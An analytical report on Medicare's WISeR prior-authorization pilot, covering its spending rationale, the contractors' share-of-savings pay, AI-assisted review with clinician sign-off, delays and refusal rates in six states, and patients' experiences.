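Medicare Advantage plans spent $192 million on skin substitutes in the third quarter of 2024, while traditional Medicare spent $2.9 billion. The private plans covered more than half of all Medicare members but paid for skin substitutes for only 3,800 patients, compared with 24,000 in traditional Medicare. They also paid about half as much per unit, but most of the spending gap came from the difference in patient numbers. HHS OIG found no obvious demographic explanation for the gap and thought the likely cause was the plans' controls, including prior authorization and negotiated prices.

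Elevance Health, an insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, estimates that traditional Medicare could have saved about $5.6 billion on skin substitutes from 2019 to 2023 by using private plans' methods. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the figure doesn't separate prior authorization from the plans' other methods.

Some of the spending was fraudulent. An Arizona couple pleaded guilty over a scheme in which Medicare was billed for unnecessary skin substitutes, including on hospice patients, and sales staff were encouraged to order pieces larger than the wounds. Medicare paid more than $600 million, an average of over $1 million per patient. Investigators also found psychiatrists and neurologists billing for these products, and providers splitting claims to stay under a computer limit of $99,999.99.

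After-the-fact enforcement was recovering or blocking little compared with what Medicare spent on skin substitutes. CMS (2025) announced that its fraud unit had stopped nearly $185 million in suspect payments for them in 2025, less than 2% of Medicare's 2024 spending on them.

### Whether the payment cut solved the problem

Wyden replied to this example twice during the July debate. He said CMS had already closed the loophole by cutting what it pays for skin substitutes, and that skin substitutes made up less than 1% of the services subject to WISeR in Washington State.

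The first reply is strong because Medicare has already changed how it pays for skin substitutes. Since 1 January 2026, it has paid a flat $127.14 per square centimetre for those it does not class as biologicals, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Part B MACs Withdraw Skin Substitute LCDs* (2025). Some previously cost more than $2,000. CMS expected the change to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%, or $19.6 billion in 2026. Unlike WISeR, the flat rate applies nationwide and doesn't make patients wait for approval. The inspector general had also called for payment reform, although the same report mentions WISeR as a second step towards addressing the problem.

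Even at the lower price, Medicare could still pay for skin substitutes that patients don't need. A doctor who can buy a product for less than $127.14 still earns more by using more of it. CMS's forecast implies that Medicare would still spend more than $2 billion on skin substitutes in 2026, at least eight times what it spent in 2019. McCarty (2025) questioned whether the cap would end the excess in *Skin substitute LCDs withdrawn, spending concerns remain*, an article in the trade publication BioWorld.

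WISeR addresses this remaining problem fairly directly. The inspector general found providers using skin substitutes at a patient's first visit, without trying anything simpler. For a typical diabetic foot ulcer, CMS requires evidence that more than four weeks of ordinary wound care has failed, and it allows at most ten applications per wound in 12 weeks. Contractors also review treatment in patients' homes, which accounted for more than half of the spending in the inspector general's data.

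However, the model leaves out skin substitutes in Washington and in Arizona, where the couple in the fraud case lived. Both states were due to be included under stricter coverage rules planned for the whole country. Those rules would have covered 18 products and excluded 158, according to *Updates to Skin Substitute LCDs Effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a notice from APMA, the podiatrists' association. CMS announced their withdrawal on 24 December 2025, a week before they were due to start. The withdrawal makes it harder for CMS to argue that skin substitutes were an urgent enough problem that the model had to go ahead.

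Wyden's Washington figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole model, because contractors do not review skin substitutes in that state, but his broader point is probably right. The 24,000 patients the inspector general counted were spread across the country, so they were probably a small share of the roughly 207,500 people whose care the model affects. Skin substitutes mattered because of their cost, and the payment cut has removed most of that cost.

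Crapo did not mention the payment cut in his speech. The $10 billion figure was a strong argument for action when CMS announced WISeR in mid-2025, but a much weaker one by July 2026. It was never a strong argument for reviewing steroid injections or bladder stimulators, whose prices had not risen as sharply. MedPAC's estimates give supporters a better argument for reviewing the injections.

### The same coverage rules

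WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules, so a patient whose request the contractor correctly refuses loses only something Medicare was never supposed to pay for. Supporters give this answer to the charge that the model breaks a promise to older people, and it is a good answer as long as the reviews are accurate.

Crapo's own remark about opaque rules complicates the case for keeping the model. If well-meaning doctors cannot tell what Medicare covers, two honest reviewers might also disagree, so a patient could lose care because of the change of reviewer that GAO emphasised. Clearer rules would help doctors in every state, with or without prior authorization.

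### Why supporters want the test to continue

CMS wants to learn from WISeR, among other things, how fast and accurate reviews are when companies use AI, whether refusals lead patients to better treatments, and whether paying contractors a share of savings works. Its call for applicants acknowledged that the evidence for using AI this way was "nascent". CMS had some grounds for optimism, because Medicare Advantage members received 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare, and it thought private plans' reviews were probably a major reason.

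Crapo warned that ending the pilot "prematurely" would deprive CMS of a useful tool. When the Senate voted, contractors had been taking requests for just over six months, and the first exemptions for doctors with good records were only due that month. Some effects will take longer to appear. CMS plans to look for signs that a patient's problem persists after a refusal, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for pain medicine, and it may also track hospital stays and deaths. If the test ended after six months, CMS would learn about the start-up problems and perhaps some early savings, but much less about patients' health.

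The resolution would also have made it hard to run the experiment again, a serious drawback if Congress is unsure whether the model works.

The argument for learning more doesn't justify running the model for all six years, though. The first agreement period ends in December 2028, which would be a natural point to decide whether to continue. The argument also doesn't resolve the objection that it is wrong to test prior authorization on patients who cannot opt out.

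The payment cut for skin substitutes took effect on the same day as WISeR, so spending on them should fall sharply everywhere in 2026. Evaluators who simply compare 2026 with 2025 would credit the model with savings that came from the lower price.

Supporters have conceded some of the risks. Before the launch, CMS wrote that the model could hurt patients if it delayed or prevented necessary care. It began with a short list of services so that everyone involved could sort out operational problems before CMS added more. It has since adjusted the process several times and warned contractors about backlogs. Crapo conceded less, blaming "misinformation" for fears of delay and telling the Senate that claims meeting Medicare's requirements "are quickly approved".

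## How contractors are paid and who decides against payment

Crapo assured the Senate that Medicare quickly approves claims that meet its requirements. That depends on the six WISeR contractors. They apply the same coverage rules as the Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs), but Medicare pays them differently. Medicare covers the cost of a MAC's reviews, as Hanson notes, so the MAC has no direct stake in whether it approves a claim. A WISeR contractor earns money only from the requests and claims it refuses, and it pays for all its reviews itself.

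Medicare has used similar incentives before. *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, compares the arrangement to that of the Recovery Audit Contractors, who look for improper payments after Medicare has paid. Doctors and hospitals have long accused those auditors of refusing payment too often, and the firm warned that WISeR contractors could become "modern-day bounty hunters". Because the auditors review treatment that patients have already had, their mistakes mainly cost hospitals money, whereas a mistaken refusal under WISeR can leave a patient untreated.

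### How CMS calculates a payment

In section 8 of its call for applicants, CMS offered contractors an unspecified percentage of the savings from their reviews. In the current contractor handbook, CMS sets it at 25% for every service and state. Critics often give a lower figure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, put the share at "as much as 20 percent" when it sued CMS for records in March 2026.

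For a refused prior authorization request, CMS calculates the payment in four steps:

1. It starts with a regional benchmark, which is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient received the service. The benchmark generally includes other items on the same claim for the same day, at current prices. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill.
2. It subtracts a discount for savings that the MAC would have made anyway. If 3% of claims for the service in that state failed on medical necessity in 2025, CMS reduces the benchmark by 3%.
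3. It takes 25% of the result.
4. It multiplies that by 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's quality score.

As a formula, with B for the benchmark, d for the discount and q for the quality multiplier:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

For a claim denied in pre-payment review, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim. The other steps are the same.

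When a change in Medicare's payment policy makes the previous year's claims a poor guide, CMS can calculate the benchmark using only claims from after the change, drawn from the MAC's whole region. Skin substitutes are an obvious candidate for this method because Medicare cut their price on the day WISeR began.

The formula measures gross savings, so CMS does not subtract what Medicare spends on the treatment a patient receives instead. If a patient is denied a nerve stimulator and has a different operation a month later, the contractor's payment stays the same, even if Medicare has saved nothing.

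### When a refusal earns nothing

A contractor receives no payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the contractor approves it. It also receives nothing if the doctor treats the patient anyway and someone successfully appeals the denied claim. If CMS has already paid the contractor, CMS takes the money back, usually by deducting it from a later payment.

CMS originally planned to hold a contractor's payment for up to a year if the doctor had resubmitted the request. It now settles each quarter's payments no earlier than 120 days after the quarter ends. CMS could not settle payments for January to March 2026 until late July, so no contractor could have received a final payment when the Senate voted on 16 July. Before settling a quarter, CMS may advance half of the expected amount, without a quality adjustment, and correct it later.

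In its public summary, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS promises only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. But under the handbook's looser rule, a request that the same doctor sends more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so a second refusal can earn the contractor a second payment. If the contractor approves the new request, no payment rule in the handbook cancels what it earned for the first refusal, even though Medicare will now pay for the treatment. The same appears to be true if another doctor's request for the same patient succeeds, because CMS counts only requests from the original doctor as resubmissions.

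Contractors are paid the same for a refusal whatever the reason. If they refuse a request because of a technical error or a missing document, and nobody corrects the mistake, they earn as much as they would for refusing unnecessary surgery. They earn nothing for dismissing a request.

### A worked example with invented numbers

If the benchmark for an operation is $4,000, the discount is 3% and the contractor has a full quality score, the contractor earns $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $970, for one payable refusal. The benchmark, discount and quality score are invented, as are the costs and volumes below.

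| What happens to the request | Contractor's income |
|---|---|
| Correct refusal that stands | $970 |
| Wrong refusal that nobody challenges | $970 |
| Wrong refusal reversed on appeal | $0 |
| Wrong refusal reversed on resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
| Approval | $0 |

In an FAQ that Warren County, NJ has posted online, CMS says contractors are paid only if they "reduce wasteful, inappropriate care". The first two rows show that this is too generous, because CMS pays for refusals that stand, and a wrong refusal can stand just because the doctor or patient gives up.

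The average income from wrong refusals depends mostly on how many of them someone gets reversed:

| Share of wrong refusals reversed | Full quality score (100%) | Middle band (95%) | Lowest band (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $970 | $922 | $873 |
| 10% | $873 | $829 | $786 |
| 50% | $485 | $461 | $437 |
| 90% | $97 | $92 | $87 |

Appeals alone are unlikely to reverse many wrong refusals. In Medicare Advantage, appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals in 2024. The share of wrong refusals reversed is probably higher, but WISeR patients cannot appeal until they have had the treatment.

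Resubmission is the stronger check because it is free, takes days and does not require treating the patient first. It also costs the contractor money, and CMS argues with some force that this encourages contractors to get the first decision right. Suppose a second review costs the contractor $100, and a clinician who has already read the file is deciding whether to refuse a patient who qualifies. Approval earns the contractor nothing more, while refusal earns it $970 if the refusal stands and loses it $100 if the doctor resubmits successfully. Wrong refusals would then be profitable on average unless doctors got about 91% of them reversed.

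The quality adjustment barely changes this result. The lowest multiplier reduces the break-even point from 91% to 90%, and contractors keep their full payment if they earn at least 85% of the available quality points. EFF made the same criticism after obtaining CMS's reporting rules for contractors, pointing out that a low score reduces a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%.

The adjustment has more effect across a whole quarter because it applies to every payment. A contractor with 1,000 payable refusals would earn $970,000 with a full score, $48,500 less in the middle band and $97,000 less in the lowest. It could make up those losses with about 53 or 111 extra refusals that stood, respectively, so a company that increased its refusals by more than about 11% could end up ahead even after the maximum deduction.

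CMS has stronger penalties than the multiplier. It can withhold a contractor's payments, demand a corrective action plan or remove the company from the model. It has already threatened to withhold payments from one contractor. Losing the contract would cost the company in this example $970,000 a quarter. The deterrent effect of that threat depends on whether CMS's audits detect wrong refusals, and the American Hospital Association doubted that they would in borderline cases.

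As the example shows, under the payment formula a contractor earns as much from a wrong refusal that stands as from a correct one, so preventing wrong refusals depends on audits, resubmissions and the company's own standards. None of this shows that any contractor has refused care to make money.

### Care that doctors stop requesting

Some doctors will probably respond to the model by requesting fewer of the listed services. A surgeon may decide that a doubtful knee operation is not worth the paperwork, or may send patients to physical therapy first. Medicare saves money in both cases, but the contractor receives nothing because CMS pays it only for refused requests or claims.

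A fall in use is limited evidence about the contractors' incentives. If doctors stop asking for the weakest cases, Medicare saves more, but the contractor has fewer refusals to earn from. A contractor that taught every doctor in its state to follow the coverage rules would lose that income. CMS nonetheless requires contractors to educate doctors, and it relies on that requirement and its own oversight to make them do it.

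Exemptions create a similar conflict. If a contractor approves 92% of a doctor's requests, it still refuses eight per hundred, which earns it up to $7,760 in the example. Once that doctor is exempt, the contractor saves the cost of the reviews but loses this income. The contractor's own decisions determine whether a doctor reaches the approval rate needed for an exemption.

### What software does before a refusal

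Patients and politicians often describe WISeR as AI refusing care. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient, Magnuson, whose doctors asked three times for approval of a steroid injection for back pain. After the third refusal, he concluded that AI had made the decision.

Under CMS's rules, software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The public payment summary applies the same requirement to pre-payment review, where the handbook's wording is less definite. If no clinician reviewed Magnuson's request, the contractor broke the rules, but a clinician may have reviewed it and agreed with the software. A patient may not be able to tell which happened from the decision letter, because CMS requires the letter to explain the refusal but not to name the clinician or describe what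 the software did.

Software can still influence a refusal without issuing it. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* describes the system of Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey. Simple automated programs handle incoming requests, and more advanced AI summarises the medical records, compares them with clinical guidelines and sorts cases by complexity. Genzeon has people oversee the process to prevent inappropriate refusals. But if the AI leaves four weeks of physical therapy out of its summary, a clinician who relies on it may refuse payment for a patient who qualifies.

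Humata Health immediately approves 88% of requests in Oklahoma, its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told Think Global Health for *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. A doctor and a nurse review the other 12% and approve many of those too. If Friese's figures are right, the software there mostly speeds up approvals, and Humata earns nothing on at least 88% of requests.

An engineer at one of the contractors, who asked not to be named, told the same publication that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI is much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. One anonymous account is not enough to outweigh CMS's written procedures, which say that the contractor decides and the MAC acts on that decision. The comparison with older software is more plausible, since CMS also accepts simple decision rules as "enhanced technology".

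About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested it. According to EFF, the company planned to approve every request automatically until it finished the work. It blamed changing requirements and CMS's decision not to delay the start. During that time, Innovaccer would have earned nothing from prior authorization, and Medicare would have risked paying for care it should not cover.

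### What the contractors' applications disclose

CMS required applicants to describe the algorithms they planned to use, the data they had trained AI on, how they checked their software and how they would manage harm from automation. Applicants also had to explain how they would find clinicians with the right expertise and estimate how much money they would save.

EFF has obtained and published applications from 66 companies, including the six that CMS chose. The companies wrote them in mid-2025, before any had reviewed a WISeR request, so the applications are better evidence of what the contractors promised than of how their systems perform. Innovaccer's trouble before launch shows how much promises and performance can differ. EFF also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information. Such tests would be more useful than the applications, particularly if they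 showed how often the software misread records from patients who qualified.

### How independent the clinician's review is

A clinician must review every refusal, which is an important safeguard but leaves the contractor a lot of discretion. CMS requires the reviewer to have an appropriate licence and relevant expertise, but its handbook does not require a doctor to review a first refusal and sets no minimum time for the review. The reviewer also works for the contractor, which earns money if the refusal stands. CMS does not say whether contractors may reward individual reviewers for refusals, and an express ban would be sensible.

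The handbook says the clinician's job is to "confirm" that a request does not meet the coverage criteria, which could mean reading the entire record afresh or checking the software's conclusion. In its call for applicants, CMS cited an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization. Much of that reduction would have to come from people spending less time on each request. Spending less time is harmless when the software finds a pain score plainly stated in the record, but riskier when a clinician has to decide whether the record shows that physical therapy failed.

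In October, EFF questioned whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS says licensed clinicians decide every recommendation against payment, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on how government uses automated decisions.

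Figures from Texas offer a little evidence that human reviewers change the outcome. EFF alleged in its lawsuit that contractors there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to Think Global Health. If that is right, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, or more than half. But software that does not approve a request has not necessarily recommended refusing it, so the figures do not show how often clinicians rejected an explicit recommendation to refuse.

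A small randomised trial suggests that a qualified person's involvement does not by itself remove the effect of a wrong AI recommendation. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who received only sound advice. However, the trial tested diagnosis, whereas a WISeR reviewer checks a record against a published list and can verify many of the criteria directly.

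Patients raised the same question about human review in 2023, when they sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over their use of algorithms in refusing coverage. ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through one automated system. The UnitedHealth case concerns software that predicted how long Medicare Advantage patients would need care after leaving hospital. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in that case but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had been wrongly refused care because of the software. WISeR patients would find it hard to bring the same contract claim, because they have no insurance policy with the company reviewing their treatment.

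### How to tell whether pay changes decisions

The refusal rate alone would not show whether contractors refuse care to make money. It could be high because doctors send weak requests or incomplete records, and CMS chose these services because it expected to find waste. A contractor could also lean towards refusal in close cases and still have a low rate if most requests were clearly valid.

CMS could learn more by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals and approvals without knowing the contractor's decision. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so far more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals would be a warning sign, though a strict reading of the rules could produce the same pattern. CMS could test this further by sending the same files to MAC reviewers, whose employers have no share in the savings.

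A contractor earns much more from refusing an expensive implant than from refusing a steroid injection. If pay affects decisions, wrong refusals should be more common for services with higher benchmarks, after allowing for how difficult the cases are. CMS could check for that pattern, for an unusually large number of doctors just below the 90% needed for an exemption, and for wrong refusals concentrated among small practices that rarely resubmit.

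To separate the software's influence on refusals from the influence of how contractors are paid, CMS would need records of how long clinicians spend on each refusal and how often they overrule the software. The American Hospital Association asked for these records. The data CMS said it would collect in its call for applicants included decisions, processing times, resubmissions and appeals, but CMS did not list clinicians' review times or how often they overrule the software.

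The most direct way to test the effect of the payment method would be to pay some contractors a fixed fee and compare their decisions with those of contractors paid a share of savings. WISeR doesn't currently allow that comparison because all six companies have the same 25% rate. Comparing the six states with others can show only the combined effect of the reviews, the software and the payment method. CMS says it wants to test this way of paying contractors, so it should vary how it pays them before the first agreement period ends in December 2028.

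## Delays, refusals and errors since January 2026

Most public information about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit, and the rest comes from hospitals, reporters and patients. CMS's internal records contain counts of requests but little about what happened to the patients involved. The hospital surveys and press reports mostly describe patients whose requests went badly.

### The lawsuit and the records it released

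On 29 January 2026, EFF asked CMS under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the model: the contractors' agreements, any tests of their software, and any audits or monitoring. CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued on 25 March, although agencies normally have 20 business days to respond, according to Healthcare Dive. In its complaint, EFF (2026) argued that the public could not judge whether the model adequately guarded against wrongful refusals.

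The September release included CMS's internal plan for the model, its agreements with the six contractors, and doctors' answers to a survey about Innovaccer. It also included status reports that the Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) emailed during the first months. Most of the figures on refusals and late decisions come from these reports. The October release added CMS's letters to four contractors, the replies, and contracts for evaluating the model, according to EFF's page about the case.

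EFF is a critic of the model, and its summaries emphasise the worst findings. But it has published the source documents, and many of the most damaging statements in them come from CMS, the MACs and the contractors.

### How long requests waited

The longest wait EFF found in the status reports was 83 days, for a request that should have been answered in three. Contractors began taking requests on 5 January, so this wait could not have reached 83 days before 29 March. That case might be a lost file. Contractors also missed the deadline for what EFF calls a "significant number" of other requests, including some in the January figures for two companies. EFF's summary does not give the percentage.

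In the March survey, doctors and their staff in Ohio described waits of weeks. One respondent had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that links a decision to the later claim. Another had watched three patients cry at the bedside as they waited to hear about bone cement injections for fractured vertebrae. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, so it cannot show how common these waits were.

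The Ohio complaints arose even though Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. An automatic approval helps only if the request reaches the contractor, the MAC generates the tracking number and the answer gets back to the doctor, so a patient could wait weeks even if no one had questioned the treatment.

The most detailed figures on waiting come from Washington state. In *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, Cantwell published an April survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association, which found that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two. The University of Washington's hospitals reported separately that approvals took 15 to 20 days, whether or not the request was urgent, and that almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural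 steroid injections.

The comparisons with earlier waits are less reliable than the reported waits. The university said approval used to take one day for urgent requests and three for others, but traditional Medicare had not required advance approval for most of these services, so those times may refer to the hospitals' own checks or to other insurers. Cantwell's report also describes the four to eight weeks in one place as the time to get approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure. Even so, 15 days is five times CMS's limit for an ordinary request.

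Hospitals had trouble with the online portal run by Virtix Health, the Washington contractor. The hospital association told Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, that only the employee who had submitted a request could follow it up, so a request could stall when that person was off sick. This would mainly affect hospitals where several people handle requests, rather than small clinics where one person handles them all.

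Hospitals told the association that they had added staff and hours to handle the requests, and that they were increasingly scheduling patients by when approval arrived rather than by medical need. That could delay a patient in severe pain whose approval was late, even if the average wait were short.

### CMS's letters to four contractors

CMS knew about many of these problems within weeks. It wrote to four of the six contractors between February and March, as Hanson reported based on the October release.

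| Date in 2026 | Contractor | What CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed technical faults and a compressed start; said it was meeting deadlines from 28 February |
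| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters; patterns of refusals that CMS questioned | No written reply in the release |

Hanson's letter to Genzeon does not give the total number of requests the company had received, so it does not show what share of them were backlogged. According to the letter to Zyter, nearly eight weeks after the model began taking requests, doctors in Arizona had received no letters explaining what was wrong with the requests Zyter had refused. They therefore could not know what to correct before resubmitting.

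Zyter told CMS that its faults "did not affect the clinical review process". That may be true of how its staff judged each request, but sound decisions would have been of little use to doctors who never received them. Zyter said its work began meeting the deadlines the day after CMS's letter.

CMS was toughest on Innovaccer. It had already postponed the company's portal opening from 5 January to 5 February. The agency demanded a corrective action plan, a written account of how and when a contractor will fix its failures, and threatened to withhold payments if Innovaccer missed the deadlines. The threat may have had little effect at that point, because a company that was approving every request would have had no refusals under prior authorization to be paid for.

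The letter to Virtix is the most important of the four for judging refusals, because the other three mainly concern late or missing answers. CMS had received several complaints from doctors and hospitals, and it wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the model's rules. The letter shows that CMS had doubts about the company's refusals as well as its speed, but it does not establish that Virtix wrongly refused anyone.

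About six months after the launch, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan too, because the company had missed deadlines for both prior authorization and reviews of treatment that patients had already received. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order did not concern the accuracy of the company's AI tools. It therefore did not resolve CMS's March question about the refusals. The missed deadlines also meant that doctors in Washington could not count on a quick decision by treating the patient first.

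### How many requests the contractors refused

Two WISeR contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to a 30 March status report that EFF published. One was Virtix, the contractor for Washington, which refused more requests than it approved. The other was probably Zyter, the contractor for Arizona, because Medicare administrative contractors (MACs) wrote these reports and Arizona is the only other WISeR state that Washington's MAC, Noridian, covers.

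Terzo (2026) cited records showing 5,944 refusals in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, a story about a retired carpenter in Washington. If this is Virtix's total, it is large for the state, where about 18,600 people received the listed services through traditional Medicare in all of 2024, according to Cantwell's report. However, one patient can account for several refusals.

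The available rates vary widely between states:

| Reviews | Period | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Virtix Health, Washington | January to March 2026 | More than half |
| Cohere Health, Texas | Early 2026 | 16% after human review |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | May to August 2026 | About 20% |
| Humata Health, Oklahoma | 2026 | Less than 12% |
| Older prior authorization programmes in traditional Medicare | 2024 | 22.9% |
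| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 7.7% |

These figures come from sources of very different quality. The Washington figure comes from an internal report. The companies themselves reported the Ohio and Oklahoma figures. The Oklahoma figure is an upper limit because reviewers there approve some requests that the software does not. The Texas figure comes from a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its complaint.

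Reviewers in Texas eventually approved 84% of requests. The sleep medicine association AASM noted that that analysis compared this figure with a national approval rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. The older programmes in traditional Medicare are a closer comparison, and they refused a larger share of requests than the Texas contractor did, although Texas looks harsh next to Medicare Advantage.

Virtix's rate was more than twice the average of the older programmes and far above the rates in Texas and Ohio for nearly the same services. Differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Doctors in Washington may have sent more incomplete records, or Virtix may have read the criteria more strictly or made more mistakes. Timing could also explain part of the difference from Ohio, where the figures start in May, after doctors had more time to learn the requirements.

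A refusal rate is the share of requests refused, and a patient may need more than one request. If a patient's first request is refused and the second is approved, the refusal rate for that patient is 50%, even though they get the treatment. Some of Virtix's refusals must have been followed by approvals, because doctors in Washington have described winning approval later. Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Brent Richardson, who works at a pain clinic in the state, had overturned many refusals.

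Nobody outside CMS and the contractors can tell how many refusals were wrong. Hospitals in the Washington survey said that refusals often conflicted with the clinical criteria and lacked a clear reason. Doctors told the state medical association that no trained physician would have made some of them. These opinions are informed, but they come from people whose requests Virtix had refused. A later approval doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, because the first request may have lacked a document.

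If Innovaccer carried out its plan to approve everything, it probably also approved some care that did not meet Medicare's criteria. The patients had no reason to complain, so these errors would not show up in surveys or press reports.

### What happened to individual patients

In the July debate, Senator Patty Murray described the best-known patient, Joanne, who waited six weeks for an epidural injection. According to the Congressional Record, Murray said a scan had shown a herniated disc pressing on Joanne's sciatic nerve and that Joanne was in pain throughout the wait.

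For comparison, Fu interviewed Jaisri Lingappa, a 67-year-old from Port Townsend who developed similar pain in 2025. She saw a specialist that August and had the injection six days later.

Joanne's case shows that the process can keep someone with a painful, well-documented condition waiting for weeks, but not how often that happens. Murray did not say whether the contractor first refused the request or took six weeks to answer it, or whether the record was complete. If Joanne's pain was recent, Medicare's existing requirement to try other treatment first may have caused some of the wait.

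Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman from Cle Elum, saw his neurosurgeon in February about severe back pain. Virtix refused him an injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request, according to Cantwell's report. The refusal therefore took at least 23 days and the approval another 26, though his doctor may have needed some of those 26 days to prepare a reply.

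Edgerly could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider would not accept this while it was contesting the refusal. He could walk again after the treatment. The review saved Medicare nothing on the injection, since he eventually got approval. If Virtix had met the three-day limit both times, even a mistaken first refusal might have delayed the injection by only a week or two.

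The main treatment planned for Keith Magnuson, the Seattle man whose doctors asked three times for an injection, was a minimally invasive operation for narrowing of the lower spine. The operation was one of the two services CMS had held back from review, but the steroid injection his doctor planned to give during it did need review. When Virtix refused the injection on 24 February, his doctor's office warned him that the whole treatment might have to wait.

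Fu asked two outside pain specialists about the combination. One routinely gives the injection during this operation, while the other usually does not but did not consider it wasteful. Neither had reviewed Magnuson's file, and he did not know why Virtix had refused. The case still shows that reviewing one small item can delay an operation that CMS had deliberately left out of WISeR.

The approval requirement burdened Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, mainly with extra travel, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a KFF Health News investigation (Tahir, 2026). For several years he had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned only after making the trip that he needed approval, so he had to go back about a month later. His clinic then asked him to come a third time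 to fill in a form about how he felt, which he has not done.

The form was probably meant to satisfy the rule that a patient must show lasting improvement before another injection. The rule is older than WISeR, but before the model few doctors would have had to prove in advance that they had followed it. The contractor in Curry's state has the highest reported rate of instant approvals, but a fast decision does not spare a patient from driving five hours to produce the evidence for it.

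These four people came to public attention because something had gone wrong. A patient whose doctor got an approval the same afternoon probably wouldn't hear about the review, let alone call a reporter or a senator. But an analysis by WP Intelligence, a research service of The Washington Post, found delays and strain on doctors' offices in all six states, according to RISE Health's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays*.

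### How CMS and the contractors responded

Virtix admitted in March that its early answers were late and had affected patients. It told Fu it had received far more requests than it expected. The company also said it uses AI only to approve requests and that a board-certified physician is involved in every refusal, which is more than CMS's rules require. In May it told Howie that such difficulties were to be expected in a pilot. That month it held an online meeting for which about 185 people signed up, but it answered none of the questions they sent in, according to the state medical association.

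CMS told Fu that it monitors response times and can order corrective action, which it later did. At a Senate hearing in April, Health Secretary Kennedy agreed with Senator Cantwell that delays in care were unacceptable and said there were "probably kinks in the system", according to Medical Economics (2026).

Crapo's assurances to the Senate in July are hard to reconcile with this. Kennedy had acknowledged the delays three months earlier, doctors in Washington had been complaining for months, and hospitals there had published their figures. CMS had also written to contractors in New Jersey and Arizona about missing decisions, though Crapo may not have seen those letters, which became public only in October.

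### Whether the process improved

The best later figures come from Ohio. In a presentation on 11 August, published as the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), Innovaccer told doctors that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%. It had dismissed about 22%, for example because the service was not on the list, and was waiting for medical records on about 15%.

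These percentages add up to more than 100, so the 80% presumably refers only to cases that Innovaccer had decided. If so, it had dismissed about 9,900 cases, was waiting for records on 6,750, and had decided about 28,000, refusing about 5,700 of them. The total includes reviews of treatment that patients had already received, so it is not a count of people waiting for care.

By then, Innovaccer had opened its portal, set up a call centre and changed its clinical criteria after hearing from doctors. But it was still getting 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70% of them from people asking what had happened to their case. The presentation gives no waiting times, so we can't tell whether Innovaccer was meeting the three-day limit.

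CMS had scheduled the first exemptions for July 2026, but Innovaccer expected to start exempting doctors with good records in early 2027. On that schedule, doctors in Ohio who nearly always meet the criteria will face at least a year of reviews before they can be exempted.

The evidence from Washington is mixed. One surgical clinic in Richland told Fu that waits had fallen from two or three weeks in mid-February to about one week in March, plus two or three working days for the tracking number. The university hospitals still reported waits of 15 to 20 days in late April, and CMS issued its order about deadlines around midsummer. The clinic may have had shorter waits because it did not have a large staff sharing the portal. In New Jersey and Arizona, the only evidence of improvement is what Genzeon and Zyter told CMS.

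### Faults of the launch and faults of the design

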